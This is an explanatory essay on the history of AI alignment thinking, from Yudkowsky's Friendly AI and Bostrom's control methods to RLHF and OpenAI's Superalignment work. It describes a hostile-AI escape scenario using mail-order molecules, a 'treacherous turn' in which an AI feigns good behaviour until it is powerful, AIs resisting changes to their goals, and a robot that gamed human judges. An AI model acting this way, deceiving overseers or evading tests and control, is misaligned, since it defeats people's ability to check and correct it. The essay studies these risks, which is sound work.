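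Hibbard had complained that Kurzweil never described what a hostile AI would do. Yudkowsky offered a scenario in which an AI with no body learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom molecules from laboratories that sell them by mail, and gets a person to combine them into simple molecular machines, which build better ones. He guessed that this might take a week. A week would seem like more than 19,000 years to a mind that runs a million times faster than a human brain.

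He didn't claim that the plan would work. A laboratory that checked its orders might stop it, or the chemistry might not go as calculated, which is common. But he argued that an AI whose first route is blocked can look for a second. This is the careful version of Kurzweil's premise. The scenario is useful because defenders can learn from it what an AI would need, and so where they might look.

Yudkowsky compared people facing a superintelligence to a wolf that faces a hunter and can't understand how a gun works or why anyone would make one. He thought this comparison suggested only one defense against hostile AI, "not to build it in the first place". He meant only AI with the wrong goals, so he was recommending something like Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment rather than Joy's broader kind. But Kurzweil could describe the design he considered dangerous in one line, as a nanomachine that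 can copy itself in nature, and nobody had a comparable test for a hostile AI.

### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky sorted plans for survival by how much cooperation they require. A *unanimous* strategy fails if even one group refuses to take part. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most people in some large group, such as a legislature. A *local* strategy needs only one team with enough talent and money. He thought that halting a technology usually requires unanimity, which is impossible, and that slowing one down requires a majority, which is very hard, but that a local effort can speed up a good technology. Raising a hundred million dollars isn't easy, he wrote, but it is much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

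Which strategy could work depends on how AI develops. If AIs improve slowly and no single one can do global damage, it may be enough for most developers to build Friendly AIs and copy one another's successes. Laws could help by requiring developers to report their methods. But if the first AI to pass some threshold pulls far ahead, its goals determine the outcome. Yudkowsky called this a *first-mover effect* and gave the human species as an example. Chimpanzees are closely related to us and have very similar brains, but humans developed language and technology a little earlier and ended up in control of the planet.

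He thought a sharp jump of this kind was more likely than not, so he planned for it. He argued that a plan made for a sharp jump should still be useful if AI grows slowly, whereas a plan that assumes slow growth could fail completely if there is a jump.

He also applied the distinction to AIs that would choose never to grow beyond a fixed level, which some people hoped to build. If these AIs can't defeat unlimited ones or prevent others from building them, he wrote, they "cancel out of the equation", because somebody will eventually build the unlimited kind and the limited ones won't be able to help.

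His own strategy is less local than it looks. One team could perhaps build a Friendly AI alone, but it would have to finish before anyone built an unfriendly one. If Shane Legg was right that building a Friendly AI would take too long, the strategy becomes at least majoritarian.

Yudkowsky also considered making people smarter first and letting them solve the problem. He compared this to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. You can't do it without understanding flight, and someone who understands flight will find it easier to build the airplane. Scanning a brain into a computer and safely improving it would require more computing power than AI does, and probably better cognitive science. He added that human brains evolved to work within narrow limits, so a greatly enhanced person might go insane. He wasn't very confident in any of this and wrote that he might change jobs if someone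 found a safe, quick method. But he wouldn't wait for one, because waiting could be fatal if AI came first.

### Smiling faces and hidden tanks

The chapter distinguishes two ways of failing to build a Friendly AI. In *philosophical failure*, the designers choose the wrong goal. In *technical failure*, the goal is fine but the machine doesn't do what its designers expect, often because they tested it in one set of conditions and used it in another.

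Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a *neural network*, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It got every test photograph right but failed in use. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story may be apocryphal, since he could find no first-hand report, but said that engineers do have to guard against such failures.

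He used it against Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that engineers build superintelligent machines to value human happiness. The machines would learn to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained on smiling faces might learn a goal that tiny pictures of smiling faces would satisfy just as well, and might fill the galaxy with them. The learned goal and the intended one would produce the same behavior during training, and different behavior only when the machine became powerful enough to make the pictures.

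Hibbard protested on the mailing list in June 2006. Yudkowsky explained that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but Hibbard had published his. In a longer reply, Hibbard argued that the story about the tanks doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general. The network in the story learns once from a fixed set of photographs, while a reinforcement learner keeps getting feedback and can correct its mistakes. He added that he had replaced his 2001 proposal in 2004. In the newer version, people's expressions of agreement would teach the machine what counts as happiness, and the happiness it recognized would then guide its actions.

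Continuing feedback is an improvement because if a machine starts making pictures of smiles, people can object and it will learn not to. This works while the machine is weak enough for the objection to matter. It also depends on people's agreement being a reliable sign that something is good for them, but OpenAI's users agreed with a flattering chatbot for several days in 2025. A powerful machine that learns from agreement is rewarded for obtaining it by whatever means work best.

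### From a design to a list of open problems

In a 2010 paper, the Singularity Institute's researchers gave up trying to guarantee results. They wanted to know what an AI is trying to do, which it might be possible to prove even if nobody can predict how the AI will do it. Nobody can tell by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue whether it will beat Garry Kasparov, they wrote, but an inspector might confirm that it is searching for winning moves and not losing ones.

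The proof has to hold while the AI rewrites itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined an AI that makes a million successive changes to its code, none of which must have catastrophic effects. If each change has the same independent chance of ruining the AI's goals, that chance can be no more than about one in a hundred million to keep the total risk at one percent. Ordinary testing can't establish that level of reliability, which helps explain why the institute turned to mathematics.

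Friendly AI researchers had one reason to hope that an AI would help preserve its own goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Most minds should protect their goals for the same reason. But Gandhi refuses only if he knows what the pill does, and an AI may misjudge a change to its own code. The argument also applies to an AI with bad goals, which would refuse a change that made it kind.

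The paper also warned that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful. It recommended research on several topics, including decision theories that remain stable when an agent changes itself, simulations of human brains, and ways to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor would win. The institute admitted that it was too small to do all this work and hoped to get others started on it.

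Reviewers thought the approach lacked substance. The 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted some of Yudkowsky's 2006 text as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, with a reply from the philosopher Colin Allen, who thought nobody could fault the warnings about philosophical and technical failure but compared them to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. He noted that Yudkowsky cited nothing later than 2004, although other researchers had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines. He also objected that Yudkowsky asked readers to "flash forward" to a superintelligent AI without explaining how it got there. Engineers improve existing machines through repeated tests, so the risks depend on which machines they start from.

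Allen was right that a warning about self-driving cars would have to be different from one about military robots. But his description of engineering also shows why Yudkowsky was worried, because repeated testing works only if people survive the failed tests.

Progress was slow. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That October, Yudkowsky told a possible funder that civilization did not seem to be dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it", according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Twelve years after a design of more than 200 pages, he was still working out what the questions were. His next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as he could, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

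### Bostrom's two kinds of control

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known treatment of the subject, divides methods of controlling a superintelligent machine into two families. *Capability control* limits what the machine can do, and *motivation selection* shapes what it wants to do. Kurzweil had missed this distinction when he wrote that no purely technical strategy could work against strong AI.

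Bostrom's scheme includes most of the proposals from the 2000 debate. The capability control methods he considered included sealing the machine off from the world, as Drexler had wanted to do with replicators. Developers could also keep it slow or ignorant, or install *tripwires*, which shut it down if it shows signs of dangerous behavior. Or they could place it among other agents who would reward it for good conduct and punish it for bad, much as Hanson and Brin hoped. Bostrom pointed out that this last method fails if one machine can overpower all the others.

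Under motivation selection, the designers could write down rules or goals directly, or they could give the machine very modest ambitions, such as answering questions. They could also start with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent, which is close to Kurzweil's merger. Or they could tell the machine how to work out for itself what it should value. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is Bostrom's main example of the last approach.

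Bostrom thought capability control could be useful for a while, especially during development, but that people would eventually have to get the machine's motives right unless they meant to confine it forever.

Bostrom's argument about testing is probably the most important one in the book for the defense-first position. Developers might keep an AI in a sealed environment until it has behaved well for years, but an AI with bad goals could pass that test for the same reason it could pass Yudkowsky's wisdom tournament. It would cooperate while it was weak and stop once it was strong enough to get its way, which Bostrom called a *treacherous turn*. Until then, its good record might persuade people that the worriers had been wrong. The institute's 2010 paper had made the same point in a sentence, and Bostrom showed how it undermines testing, the method engineers normally use to gain confidence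 in a machine.

The argument doesn't show that an AI will have bad goals or that it will understand its situation before it makes a revealing mistake. An AI that is only a little better than people at some things and worse at others might make such a mistake early. Researchers would then have something to study, which is roughly what Allen wanted.

### The roots in machine learning

Alignment research grew out of Friendly AI and also out of work on ordinary learning programs, where researchers faced the same problem of telling a machine what to do. In 2000, the year of Joy's essay, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It reversed the usual procedure of reinforcement learning by starting with observed behavior and working out what reward would explain it. The method may let a machine learn a goal that nobody can write down, such as good driving.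 Russell later became one of the best-known academics to warn about superintelligence, and he helped popularize the phrase "value alignment".

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues (2016) brought the subject to many more machine-learning researchers with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases, or cover up a mess so that it no longer saw any dirt. They asked how to prevent such accidents, and how to supervise the robot when checking all its work would take too long. They thought researchers could study these questions without assuming anything about superintelligence, because the same faults appear in weak systems. This largely answers Allen's complaint, since the work starts from machines that already exist.

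A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. Writing a formula for a good backflip is difficult, so they showed a person pairs of short video clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to predict the person's choices, and they trained the robot to move in ways the program predicted the person would prefer. The person made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. AI companies later used the same method to make chatbots helpful and polite.

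In another of the team's experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the people judging the clips approved. This is the failure Yudkowsky had expected from Hibbard's smiling faces, on a tiny scale and without harm. The judges rewarded what looked like success from one camera angle, and training reinforced the easiest way to produce it, without the robot planning to deceive anyone. The team fixed the problem by giving the judges better visual cues, but that works only when people know what to look for.

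### OpenAI's promise of 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI described the difficulty in terms similar to Kurzweil's. Its announcement *Introducing Superalignment*, by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, said that existing alignment methods rely on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. OpenAI had no solution, so it set up a team to find one within four years and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured.

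The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run many copies of it to work on aligning more capable systems. It would also use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests could detect them.

This is close to Drexler's and Hibbard's use of trusted machines, and it has the same weak point, because somebody has to align the first researcher. But the first researcher need only be about as capable as a person, so people have some chance of checking it. Each generation then has to be trustworthy enough to help align the next, and a mistake in one may pass to all later ones.

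The team soon tested one part of the problem. Nobody could experiment on a superintelligence, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) used a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. They had a model at about the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, label examples of language tasks. They then trained the far more capable GPT-4 on those labels. If GPT-4 had copied the labels, mistakes included, it would have performed at GPT-2's level. With a training method that reinforced its own confident answers, it usually performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

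To measure this, they compared the student with its teacher and with the same strong model trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the model trained on correct labels 90, the student has recovered half the gap. The student can do better than its teacher because it has already learned a great deal about language, and the labels mainly specify which task to perform.

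The result counts against the strongest reading of Kurzweil's premise, since a weaker supervisor did get useful work from a stronger model. But the stronger model still fell short of what it could do, and the method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires. Burns and colleagues also warned that human mistakes may be easier for a superhuman model to imitate than GPT-2's were for GPT-4. The experiment also didn't test a model with a reason to resist its supervisor, as an AI in the middle of a treacherous turn would have.

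OpenAI dissolved the team before its four years were up, after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and moved the remaining members to other teams. Leike said publicly that safety had been losing out to new products. His complaint shows how much a local strategy depends on the company that pays for it. Because it is about priorities, it doesn't show that the research plan was wrong.

### What Kurzweil said later

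Kurzweil returned to the subject in December 2014, a few months after Bostrom's book came out, because Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned about AI. In *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for *Time*, he wrote that AI was in one or two billion hands rather than one or two. He expected conflicts between groups of people who all had AI, but took comfort from the long decline in violence. He recommended the Asilomar guidelines for genetic engineering as a model for safety, since the field had caused almost no harm in the decades that followed. He thought the most important way to keep AI safe was to improve human government and social institutions.

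This repeats his 2005 appeal to an open society, with billions of smartphone owners in place of the free market. The essay barely covers machines that pursue their own goals. Asilomar is also an awkward model, because he had written that methods for controlling other technologies would not work on strong AI. The biologists who met there did not have to control anything more intelligent than themselves.

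Kurzweil went further in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), whose chapter on peril treats superintelligent AI as the most serious danger. He repeated that an AI smarter than its makers might find a way around any precaution, and that no general strategy can definitively overcome this. But he now distinguished misuse by people from two kinds of misalignment. In one, the programmers give the AI a goal that doesn't match their intentions. In the other, the AI learns an unwanted way of pursuing its goal. These are nearly the same as Yudkowsky's philosophical and technical failures.

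He also described technical work on the problem as promising, though far from finished. In one method, two AIs debate and point out flaws in each other's arguments so that a person can judge between them. In another, people use weaker AIs to help align stronger ones. He no longer asked for an absolute guarantee, though he had set Yudkowsky's proposals aside in 2005 because they lacked one.

Kurzweil changed his answer but kept the premise that had led to his concession, that no strategy is certain to work. Even so, it may be worth trying several that might. He still put much of his trust in good institutions and in merger with AI, and he never explained how institutions run by people would correct a superintelligence if the technical work failed.
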